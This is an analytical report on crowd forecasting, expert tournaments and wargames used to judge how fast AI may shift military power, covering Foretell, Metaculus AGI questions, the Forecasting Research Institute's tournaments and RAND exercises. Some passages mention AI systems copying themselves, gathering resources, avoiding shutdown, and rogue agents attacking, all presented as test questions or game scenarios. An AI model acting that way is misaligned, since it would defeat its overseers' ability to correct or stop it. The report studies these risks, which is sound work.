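From 2010 to 2014, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament to find the best ways to forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania, won every year by pooling forecasts from many volunteers. But IARPA's tournaments favored questions that were easy to resolve over those that mattered most for policy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*.

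CSET, the Georgetown think tank, launched a platform called Foretell in 2020 to connect such small questions to larger ones. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, started with three scenarios for 2025, which differed in how tense US-China relations were and whether the AI industry was booming. They broke each scenario into trends that would precede it, such as growing Pentagon investment in AI research, and chose figures to track each trend, such as the value of the Pentagon's AI research contracts. Software extended the past figures into the future, and the crowd made its own forecasts. The researchers then calculated how far the two differed:

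trend departure = (crowd forecast − projection) ÷ width of the projection's 95 percent interval

Dividing by the interval's width gives a departure from a steady trend more weight than an equal departure from an erratic one. For US-China trade in 2020, the projection was $635 billion and its interval was $151 billion wide. The crowd expected $510 billion, a departure of −0.8, and the actual figure was $560 billion, a departure of −0.5. The crowd correctly expected trade to fall below its trend but overestimated the shortfall.

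Across the first 16 of these measures to resolve, the crowd's average error was 0.34, compared with about 0.56 for the projections. According to CSET's *Crowd outperforms projections from historical data in early results*, the crowd did better on eight, worse on three and about the same on five. CSET warns that the sample is small and that some questions stayed open during the period being forecast, so forecasters may have seen some of the data.

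Two of the crowd's largest errors were on the Pentagon's AI contracts and grants, which forecasters expected to rise well above trend but which fell below it. This modestly supports defense analysts who expect armed forces to adopt AI slowly. It is only indirect evidence of how fast they field AI, because a research contract may never produce anything soldiers use.

Using the measures to assess the scenarios also takes judgment. Page and colleagues measured US-China tension by averaging trade, visas, public opinion and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace, and got a trend departure of 0.6. Giving trade half the weight and the flights a tenth would have raised it to 0.8, so they chose not to calculate a single figure for each scenario.

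In January 2022 Foretell became part of INFER, a forecasting platform for US intelligence, defense and foreign policy officials. The University of Maryland's intelligence and security laboratory ran it with the software company Cultivate Labs. According to RAND Forecasting Initiative records, Open Philanthropy provided seed money. INFER's staff used the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to divide American competitiveness in AI into six factors: strategy, talent, innovation, protection of technology, microelectronics and associated technologies. The factors did not include what armed forces had fielded, so even perfect forecasts of all six could have missed a change in military power.

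RAND took over in 2024 and renamed the platform the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In May 2025, RAND hoped to make it the world's leading crowd-forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025), but it had closed by August 2026. The RAND Forecasting Initiative archive lists 3,433 forecasters and 409 published questions, 298 of them scored.

Earlier attempts to establish crowd forecasting in US intelligence failed for bureaucratic reasons, according to Perry World House (2022). *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) presents forecasting as an addition to analysts' existing methods, which may meet less resistance than a competing method would.

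### Drones, contracts and chips

Foretell put the same questions to some defense specialists and AI researchers. In *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement*, Page (2021) surveyed 17 people with ties to the Pentagon, industry or universities about the Pentagon's future relationship with Silicon Valley. They included Horowitz and Brundage, who have very different expectations of AGI. Page compared the participants' answers on 19 measures with those of 382 Foretell forecasters. However, he grouped the participants by how optimistic they were about the relationship, so the results do not show whether defense specialists and AI researchers differed.

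One question was whether the United States would acknowledge, within a year, using an autonomous drone to identify a human target and attack it with lethal force. The participants gave this a 10 percent chance on average, and the crowd gave it 17 percent. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone* (2021) lists the question as "suspended", so it does not show which forecast was better.

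A "no" would have shown only that the government had not admitted to such an attack, not that none had happened. The wording of a question matters too. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that people commonly describe autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The automatic guns that the US Navy has used since 1980 arguably fit this description, so a question that asked only about "autonomous weapons" could have resolved "yes" before anyone entered a forecast.

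Contract revenue is easier to measure. Page's participants expected five large technology companies to receive about $1.6 billion a year from the Pentagon by mid-2024, while the crowd expected $1.4 billion. These sums could indicate the companies' willingness to work with the military, but not whether their products made it stronger.

RAND researchers used the platform in 2024 to study whether China could build advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips, despite American export controls. They planned to compare the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND's own analysts, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND’s 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024). China's access to these machines affects how much AI it can train and run, so the answer matters to both defense analysts and AI-risk researchers.

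Questions that depend on a government's findings can fail when policy changes. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, forecasters gave a 90 percent chance that the US government would deem that someone had trained an AI model with at least 10²⁶ operations before 2026. Metaculus annulled the question, *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), on January 20, 2025, probably because President Trump took office that day and revoked the executive order that had set a reporting threshold at this level. Forecasters therefore received no credit, even if they were right about the technology.

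### Metaculus dates for AGI

Metaculus also hosts some of the most widely quoted forecasts of AGI. In its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), forecasters predict when someone will devise, test and publicly announce such a system. According to a blog post copied by Longterm Wiki, a reference site, the system must pass a very hard test of humanlike conversation and have the robotic skills to assemble a complicated model car. An AI that could plan a war but lacked those robotic skills would therefore not qualify.

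| Date of reading | Median date for the first general AI | Record |
|---|---|---|
| December 22, 2024 | January 1, 2032 | Metaculus |
| February 22, 2025 | April 4, 2030 | Metaculus |
| February 26, 2026 | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| March 15, 2026 | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| July 26, 2026 | November 8, 2030, or October 2032 | Metaculus |

The last row has two dates because records of the Metaculus question list from that day conflict. October 2032 is closer to the March reading, but a jump to 2030 can't be ruled out. The median date moved 21 months earlier in the two months to February 2025, then was pushed back by three years over the following year.

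These movements are small compared with the forecasters' uncertainty. In February 2025, the middle half of the combined forecast ran from October 2026 to April 2038. The median date for AGI was three years later in the 2026 forecast than in the 2025 one, but this doesn't by itself show that experts had learned something that delayed AGI. The change may partly reflect who was answering, since anyone could join and the group had grown from about 1,500 to 1,800 forecasters.

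A companion question has an easier standard. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* requires one system to pass a set of tests that includes school mathematics and an old video game. In December 2024, the median forecast was December 11, 2026. The conflicting records give the forecast as of July 26, 2026, as either September 3, 2027, or August 23, 2028. The forecast had at one point been January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the date forecast in early 2020, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The question was still open after January 2026.

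All of these dates concern capability pace, not fielding pace or effect pace.

### Why military effect is hard to score

A good forecasting question needs an answer that the public can see, but the most important facts about military AI are often secret and may become more so. In *USG Role in Advanced AI Development*, participants estimated a 46 percent chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control a US government-led project to build a very advanced AI system. In that case, a public platform might be unable to resolve even a question about whether the system existed.

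Another obstacle, besides secrecy, is vagueness. *Improving Intelligence Analysis Adopting the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2023), from MITRE, a research organization that works for the US government, observes that outcomes in intelligence work can remain vague even in hindsight. If China backed down in a dispute over an island, for example, it might have feared American AI, American submarines or the cost of sanctions, and opening every archive might not settle which mattered most.

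Wars between great powers would provide stronger evidence, but they are rare. If the chance of one were 1 percent a year, the chance of seeing any in 20 years would be only 18 percent. Even after a war, the cause of victory would be in doubt, because the winner might also have had more ships, closer bases or better allies.

"Advantage" also lacks an agreed measure. A navy could have a large advantage in finding submarines and none in defending ports. Even after the event, forecasters who disagree about whether AI has shifted the balance might be answering different questions.

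Long horizons make these problems worse. Foretell, INFER and the RAND Forecasting Initiative together lasted about six years, so a question about 2035 would have come due almost a decade after the platform closed. Metaculus scheduled the final resolution of its AGI question for December 24, 2199. A skeptic who thinks AGI will never arrive has little reason to update her forecast for a score that nobody alive today is likely to see.

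Forecasts on old questions can become out of date. Metaculus has asked how much more computation the largest AI model from a non-authoritarian country will have used than the largest from an authoritarian one by 2030. In June 2026 the estimate was 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, only about 7 percent of the estimated total for Grok 4, a model released in 2025. Forecasters may expect the two groups of countries to be almost level, or they may have answered when all models were much smaller and not updated their forecasts.

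Even short-term questions can stay unresolved if nobody does the administrative work. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* found many AI questions overdue for resolution. One person who had written many of them promised to resolve up to 40 within weeks, but had not done so 18 months later.

### Stand-ins for military power

Nobody can directly score a claim like "AI has changed the balance of power," so organizers have to ask about something measurable instead. A useful substitute measure must be public, and an unexpected result should make people on both sides reconsider.

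Page's study shows why the second condition matters. Nearly half of the people who expected relations between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley to improve thought a stronger technology sector would help, while none of the others did. An accurate forecast of technology companies' revenue could not have settled this, because they disagreed about what effect the revenue would have.

The table applies the same test to possible measures of military AI. The reactions are what one might expect from each group's usual arguments.

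| Stand-in | Defense analysts | AI-risk researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of combat units equipped with a particular AI system | Good evidence of fielding, if the units train with it | Too narrow, because one copy of a powerful cyber weapon might be enough |
| Months from signing a contract to equipping the first unit | Good evidence, because delay is a main reason to expect slow change | Relevant to drones, less so to AI running in a company's data center |
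| Computation used to train each country's largest model | Weak evidence about armed forces | Good evidence of capability, if secret models are rare |
| Disclosed break-ins by AI agents | Evidence of capability, but not of lasting military damage | A useful warning, though companies may hide some cases |
| Losses in exercises between forces with and without AI | Strong evidence, if the side without AI can adapt | Strong evidence, if the AI is among the best available |

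The number of units fielded and the length of procurement delays are the easiest military measures to define, but they would mostly test the defense analysts' view. If the army cut its usual delay from six years to one, an analyst who expected slow adoption should reconsider. If the delay stayed at six years, an AI-risk researcher could still argue that AGI will not need the army's procurement system to disable a rival's networks.

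Both measures also need careful wording. An army could report 40 "equipped" brigades after giving each one a chatbot. It would be better to ask how many brigades had used a named system to plan a major exercise, as confirmed by an outside auditor. Procurement time should be measured from when the army first asks for a system. Otherwise officials could shorten the recorded delay by spending longer on paperwork before signing the contract.

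Exercises are the measure both groups are most likely to accept, but armed forces rarely publish the results in enough detail. Governments could let a security-cleared auditor announce only whether the AI-equipped side met a target set in advance. This would work only if outsiders trusted the auditor and the opposing side were free to hack, deceive or avoid the AI, as a real enemy would.

Before opening such a question, a platform could borrow a step from the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional trees and ask both groups how much each possible answer would change their estimate of the chance of a shift in power. If a defense analyst says that a win by the AI-equipped side would raise his estimate from 3 to 12 percent, and a researcher says that a loss would lower hers from 42 to 25 percent, the answer would be worth waiting for. If neither estimate would move by more than a percentage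 point, the platform should look for a different question.

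## Tournaments that pit superforecasters against experts

A tournament can make people who disagree argue before they forecast, whereas on a forecasting platform they can enter their numbers without ever speaking to each other. In 2022, and in a smaller project published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together specialists, many of them worried about AI, and superforecasters, most of whom were much less worried. Neither project brought the two groups' views much closer. The institute has since scored some of the 2022 forecasts, and the results are a useful guide to designing a similar contest about military AI.

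### The tournament of 2022

An ordinary forecasting tournament rewards accuracy, so it needs questions that can be settled soon. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (March 2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued that such tournaments are poorly suited to threats to humanity's survival, because forecasters wait decades for feedback and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. Both problems also apply to forecasting a war between great powers.

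The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October that year, was an attempt to get around them. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in various fields. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the results to estimate biological dangers, describes the sequence. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organizers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second debate, and everyone then submitted individual forecasts again.

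Participants could win prizes for persuasive written arguments. For questions about years after 2030, the organizers also used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say. Participants with unusual views of 2100 can state them and still score well if they know how unusual those views are. The participants who best predicted others' answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. But the Forecasting Research Institute cautions that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together. Their higher scores may therefore reflect only their familiarity with one another's views.

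These were the median final forecasts. A catastrophe means that more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people survive.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.55% |
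| A nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people by 2030 | 4% | 4.5% |

The experts' estimate was twice the superforecasters' for nuclear catastrophe and almost six times theirs for AI catastrophe. But only 13 nuclear experts answered the questions about 2100, and only four answered the one about 2030.

Participants also forecast which country would be the first to use a nuclear weapon against another nuclear power or its ally by 2030. Both groups thought Russia was the most likely, with superforecasters putting the probability at 1 percent and the nuclear experts at 1.87 percent. None of these questions were about whether AI would make war more likely or shift the balance between states, so the answers don't forecast how fast AI will change military power.

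The written arguments show how hard it is to estimate the probability of such a rare event. Some participants started from the one or two hostile uses of nuclear weapons in 77 years, depending on whether Hiroshima and Nagasaki count separately, which gives 1.3 or 2.6 percent a year. Others treated the Second World War as a special case and started from zero. Some of those then used the "rule of three", by which an event that has not happened in *n* years could still have a yearly chance of up to about 3/*n*, or 3.9 percent here. The choice of starting point can affect a forecast more than anything the forecaster later learns about missiles or leaders.

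### Why so few minds changed

Astral Codex Ten, a blog that follows forecasting closely, explains in *The Extinction Tournament* that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill were meant to produce agreement, but they did not. The institute's summary, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others.

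Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since nobody would prove them wrong about 2100 any time soon. They report in support that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones. These participants also overestimated how worried others were.

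The format may have contributed. In comments on the institute's announcement, one participant said that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. His team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another participant had wanted to set up calls. The tournament had 59 questions. According to a third commenter, 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. People who would not commit months to a written discussion of extinction might still change their minds when talking in person.

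Doubts about whether AGI would arrive explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that AGI existed by 2070. The superforecasters who replied raised their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' without that assumption and six times with it. Only about 20 experts replied, but on these figures most of the disagreement was about what AGI would do.

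All these numbers are now history. Participants made their last changes on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

### What the short-run questions showed

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions (counting each target date separately) were known. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute reports that the superforecasters and the experts had both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more.

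| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on every row, but both groups did poorly on the olympiad. Treated as single forecasts, their olympiad figures earn Brier scores of 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters. Lower scores are better, and someone who answered 50 percent to everything would have scored 0.25.

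Both groups made the opposite mistake on green technology, expecting too much progress, and here the experts did worse. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons in 2024, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50.

The experts tended to expect faster technical progress in general, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate. The kind of question may also matter. Participants predicted progress that was too slow on AI test scores and too fast on carbon capture. A laboratory can raise a test score by training a better model, but somebody has to finance and build a carbon-capture plant. An army's purchases are more like the plant, so a forecaster who was right about AI in the laboratory could easily be wrong about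 AI in the army. This analogy rests on only a handful of questions, but it is a reason to score forecasts of capability and fielding separately.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two very simple methods, which were to assume no change and to extend the existing trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but there was still no sign that it beat extending the trend.

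People who did well on the short-run questions were about as worried about 2100 as people who did badly, with all the correlations close to zero. This is the most important result for long-range disputes. The next large batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

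### The search for cruxes

Debating a few well-chosen questions might change more minds than debating 59. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about a larger issue. In 2024 the institute published a study that aimed to find cruxes about AI. It was an "adversarial collaboration", which means that people who disagree carried it out together. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* had 22 participants, some of them concerned domain experts and the others skeptics who were mainly superforecasters. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent.

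Participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the two sides by about 1 percentage point. Again, neither side moved far toward the other during the study.

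The skeptics and the concerned group disagreed much less about the distant future. The skeptics saw a 30 percent chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, such as through a collapse in population or well-being, and the concerned group saw a 40 percent chance. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would become dangerous, and timing is also a large part of the dispute over military power.

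Even a question about a dramatic event is a crux only if the answer would change a forecaster's estimate. The institute's page of data and code for the study, *adversarial collab*, gives the example of Eve, who puts the chance of an AI disaster at 3 percent. She sees a 15 percent chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030. But her estimate for an AI disaster would stay at 3 percent whether or not the attack happened, so the question has no value for her.

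A question may fail to narrow the gap between two people's forecasts even if its answer would change both. Suppose a defense analyst sees a 3 percent chance that AGI will upset the military balance, and an AI-risk researcher sees a 42 percent chance. Before an audited exercise between a force with advanced AI and one without it, the analyst gives the AI side a 10 percent chance of winning, and the researcher gives it 85 percent.

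| | Analyst | Researcher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate today | 3% | 42% | 39 points |
| If the AI side wins | 12% | 45% | 33 points |
| If the AI side loses | 2% | 25% | 23 points |

Either result narrows the gap, because each surprises one of them more than the other. Each person's numbers are also consistent. The analyst's 12 and 2 percent, weighted by the 10 and 90 percent chances he gives the two results, average to 3 percent, and the researcher's average to 42 percent in the same way.

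If both give the AI side an even chance of winning, the analyst would go to 5 percent after a win and 1 percent after a loss, and the researcher to 52 or 32. The gap would grow to 47 points or shrink to 31, which averages to 39, the same gap they started with. Whatever the numbers, when two people agree on how likely an answer is and their own estimates are consistent, they cannot expect the answer to bring them closer on average. The best cruxes are therefore questions on which the two sides expect different answers.

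Such questions were scarce in 2022. According to a passage quoted in the comments on the institute's announcement, the participants most and least worried about AI showed "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators. If two groups expect the same things over the next few years, they will learn little from those years about whose view of 2100 is right.

### The panel's forecasts in 2026

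The institute's ongoing survey panel, LEAP, includes members of the public as well as AI experts and superforecasters. Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found in the panel's first large report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, that the great majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company heads' warnings about imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, so their median is a poor guide to what any particular expert believes.

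In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete, a figure published by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR measures how long its test tasks take skilled people, then estimates the task length at which an AI model succeeds 80 percent of the time. When the survey opened on April 20, the highest estimate for any model was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the public 3 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, 18 minutes short of the experts' year-end forecast.

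Panelists also forecast when AI would manage eight-hour tasks with the same reliability. The median date was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Getting from 3.1 to 8 hours takes fewer than one and a half doublings. If each doubling took a full year, AI would reach eight hours around September 2027. It would get there as late as the start of 2030 only if each doubling took more than two and a half years. The experts' median of 2030 now looks late, although most panelists may have answered before they saw the Mythos result, and a single model's score is uncertain.

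The institute had already reached a similar view in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from an earlier round of the panel. It wrote that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, a judgment only about how fast AI capabilities are advancing.

The superforecasters, who had been more skeptical about AI than the experts in 2022, were slightly ahead of the experts on task length by 2026. They had also raised their estimates of AI's importance by more. Panelists rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale in summer 2025 and again nine months later. Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which halved the gap. The panelists are a different sample from the 2022 participants, so the change since then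 can't be measured exactly. Still, nine months of news seems to have narrowed the gap between the two groups more than four months of paid argument did.

### A tournament for military AI

None of these projects put defense analysts and AI-risk researchers on opposite sides. A tournament could do so with 40 people from each community, but the organizers would need to start with about 80 from each if half dropped out, as half the experts did in 2022. Each side should include some people who disagree with most of their colleagues.

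Everyone would first answer the same short-run questions, which would resolve at the end of each of the next three years. For capability, they could forecast METR's 80 percent task length. For fielding, they could forecast the procurement delay for a particular AI system and the number of brigades that use it in an audited exercise. Beside these forecasts, the organizers would publish two automatic ones, one assuming no change and one extending the trend. A ministry should know whether the 80 specialists can beat the trend forecast before it relies on them.

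A second, shorter list of questions would cover effect. Before the debate, pairs with one member from each community would propose cruxes and fill in a table like the one about the exercise. The organizers would keep only questions on which the two communities expected different answers and whose answers would substantially change at least one community's views. A small precedent is METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a survey run with the institute. It asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters what would follow if AI sped up AI research, partly to find where they disagreed most about what test results mean. In a military version, participants would be asked what should follow if, say, an AI system found most of the submarines in an exercise.

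The debate should be smaller and livelier than in 2022, with teams of four, two from each side, holding calls about five questions instead of 59. Each participant would also predict the other community's median answers. Organizers could use these predictions to find misunderstandings, but not to judge who is right about war. If AI researchers thought the typical officer expected no change before 2060, but the officers' median answer was 2040, publishing the answers would resolve some of the dispute.

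The answer format also needs testing when probabilities are very small. When the institute asked members of the public to estimate the chance of extinction in odds instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. Specialists' answers probably vary less with the format, but a forecaster who means "very unlikely" might write 1 percent in one format and 1 in 10,000 in the other. The organizers could ask half of each group for percentages and the other half for odds, then compare the answers.

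### Whether the skill carries over to war

Skill at forecasting procurement delays may not carry over to forecasting wars. The 2022 results support this concern, since accuracy on short-term questions had no connection with views about 2100. Waiting to score forecasts about wars would hardly help show which group forecasts better. Superforecasters gave a 1.5 percent chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2024, and nuclear experts gave 2 percent. It did not happen, and the two groups' Brier scores differed by less than 0.0002.

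Larger disagreements would also take a very long time to settle this way. If one forecaster puts the chance of a great-power war at 1 percent a year and another puts it at 3 percent, ten years without one are only 1.2 times as likely under the first forecast. A reader who considered both forecasts equally likely to be right at the start would then be 55 percent confident in the first. If at least one war broke out during the decade, she would be about 73 percent confident in the second.

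Some evidence suggests that expertise can help over long periods. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts of up to 25 years that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997. The specialists did better on which countries would acquire nuclear weapons but not on which borders would change, though both events are rare. A plausible reason is that a nuclear program takes years and leaves evidence that experts can recognize, while borders often move after a sudden collapse or invasion.

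Militaries field AI gradually, much as countries build nuclear programs, with budgets, contracts and training that build up over years. A disarming strike with AI would be more like the sudden collapse. So three years of good scores on fielding would be a fair reason to trust a forecaster about fielding over the next ten years, but a poor reason to trust her about whether a president would risk a war.

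The organizers should therefore score forecasts of each kind of pace separately and say in advance how they will use the scores. If the AI researchers forecast capability better and the defense analysts forecast fielding better, a ministry could take the date of the technology from the researchers and the delay from the analysts, even if few people in either group believed that combination. The ministry would have no track record for the last step, from fielded AI to a changed balance of power, so it should plan with both groups' estimates.

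## Where the exercises agree and where they stay divided

Until forecasters build such a record, a ministry that wants expert views on AGI and national security has to rely mostly on reports from games and workshops. Much of their advice is the same. Participants want governments to have people who can test AI systems, working arrangements with AI companies, infrastructure that can survive an attack, and plans written before a crisis. They remain divided on whether a lead in AGI would last, whether to race China or seek an agreement, and how quickly armed forces could use the technology.

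RAND has added several reports to those described so far. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* draws on 26 games about lost jobs, falling tax revenue and the power of AI companies. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games in which China exploits Americans' anger about AI and then attacks AI facilities. A newsletter article, *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, describes the six runs of Cyber Surprise, a scenario in which a Chinese AI system repairs China's networks so quickly that American spies start losing access to them. Cyberattacks then hit the United States and Taiwan.

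The table compares the main findings that organizers published. A dash means those findings include no position on the question, though participants may have discussed it. The table omits papers written without a workshop or game.

| Organizer and exercise | Date | Instrument | AGI assumed? | Should government judge AI claims itself? | Does a lead last? | Race or agreement with China? | What limits speed? | How soon do military effects follow? |
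|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Intelligence Rising | 2020–2024 | Wargame, 43 games | No, teams try to build it | Should invest in anticipating advances | Often several winners | Agreement, though hard to reach | Chip shortages, but only partly | Instability before AGI, no date |
| CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office, Ottawa | March 2025 | Workshop | Superintelligence in three of five scenarios | — | Perhaps permanently, by premise | Agreement | Technical bottlenecks or policy | Possibly by 2030 |
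| RAND, Robot Insurgency | Spring 2025 | Tabletop, 4 runs | Rogue AI agents | Yes | — | Cooperation against a rogue AI | — | — |
| CSET, automated AI research | July 2025 | Workshop | No | Wanted companies to disclose more | — | — | Divided over research bottlenecks | — |
| Federation of American Scientists, US Capitol | September 2025 | Workshop | No | Yes | Early adopters may build up advantages | Doubts about a simple race | — | No agreed date |
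| RAND, Two Moonshots | Published October 2025 | Tabletop, 6 runs | A company claims it | Yes | Divided | Divided | Money, energy and data | — |
| RAND, Cyber Surprise | 2025 | Tabletop, 6 runs | Advanced cyber AI | Lacked intelligence on both countries' AI | Some feared so | Many favored escalation | — | Within about a week, by premise |
| RAND, Viral Uplift | Published April 2026 | Tabletop, 10 runs | AI that can design a virus | — | — | — | — | — |
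| RAND, economic and societal impacts | April 2025–May 2026 | Tabletop, 26 games | Yes | Yes | — | No easy answer | — | — |
| RAND, Societal Warfare | June 2025–April 2026 | Tabletop, 7 games | Advanced AI | Yes, wanted more visibility | — | — | — | — |
| RAND Europe and partners, cyber misuse | Published July 2026 | Tabletop, 3 sessions | No | Yes | — | — | — | — |

None of the eleven entries in the last column gives the participants' own estimate of when AI would shift the military balance. The only dates there come from the scenarios.

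### Agreement on preparation

People can agree on how to prepare without agreeing on how soon AGI will matter. Suppose a defense analyst sees a 3 percent chance that AGI will upset the military balance, an AI-risk researcher sees a 42 percent chance, and an upset would cost their country $1 trillion. A $50 million planning office that reduced the loss by 1 percent, or $10 billion, would be worth its cost if the chance of an upset were above 0.5 percent, so both would support it. A $200 billion emergency program that prevented the whole loss would be worth its cost only if the chance were above 20 percent, so only the researcher would support it.

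Their agreement on the planning office is therefore very weak evidence about pace, because to support it each needs only to think the chance is more than 0.5 percent or to see some other use for the office.

The exercises agree most broadly on the need for technical assessment inside government. Players wanted it when a company claimed to have AGI, when a rogue AI attacked and when criminals misused an ordinary model. But experts disagree about what to measure. Participants at the Capitol thought scores on tests such as the law school admission exam were a poor guide, and preferred to know whether an AI system could automate research or work alone for long periods. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study of competition over AGI, says officials should also watch how fast a country deploys AI, how heavily it invests in hardware, and how much its AI improves through use. Even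 accurate tests of every new model could miss those changes.

Closer "engagement" with AI companies covers an even wider range of policies, and an official who wants to subsidize a company could endorse it alongside one who wants the power to take it over. Many Two Moonshots players wanted to help the companies with capital and energy. At the Capitol, participants wanted a secure channel through which companies could report incidents without fear of punishment. The European officials saw public funding and government contracts as leverage to get information from developers. In the economic games, players feared that a few companies could resist oversight and capture the political process, and RAND recommends playbooks for everything from sharing information to emergency intervention.

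Resilient infrastructure is easier to agree on because power stations and hospitals need backups anyway. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a strategy based partly on resilience. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race to AGI or slow it. Protecting the industry would be useful at almost any pace of AI progress, but countermeasures are harder to plan without a view of how soon those forces will appear.

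Protective measures can have serious drawbacks. Two Robot Insurgency groups discussed building shutdown switches into connected machines, and Smith and colleagues report that players raised concerns about security and civil rights. A switch that lets the government stop every delivery robot would also attract hackers.

The agreement on writing plans before a crisis is the weakest evidence, because RAND's notetakers look for missing playbooks and are almost certain to find some. The specific proposals are more informative. The European officials wanted to decide in advance when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. RAND recommends emergency tax and spending powers that would take effect once job losses passed a set level. Both proposals require someone to choose a threshold, and people who expect slow change would probably choose differently from people who expect a sudden upheaval.

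### Would a lead last?

The games gave conflicting impressions of first-mover advantage. In Cyber Surprise, some players feared a lasting shift in power and wanted to use America's remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared. In Intelligence Rising, several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time. The games' designs contributed to both results. RAND's script for Cyber Surprise took away American access, and Intelligence Rising is played in turns, so two teams can tie even if one would have finished months earlier in real life.

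Sytsma uses an economic model to ask when a lead would grow and when it would fade. The model tracks the gaps between two economies in AI quality, AI use and amount of hardware. Better AI encourages wider use, which provides experience that improves the AI further, and the profits pay for more hardware. Meanwhile, the follower can copy the leader's technology and invest in its own.

Suppose the leader starts 10 percent ahead. Each year, feedback adds 30 percent to the gap and copying removes 20 percent of it, so the gap grows by 10 percent a year and reaches about 26 percent after ten years. If feedback adds only 20 percent and copying removes 30 percent, the gap shrinks to about 3.5 percent over the same period. Nobody knows these rates for AGI, so two well-informed players can reach opposite conclusions.

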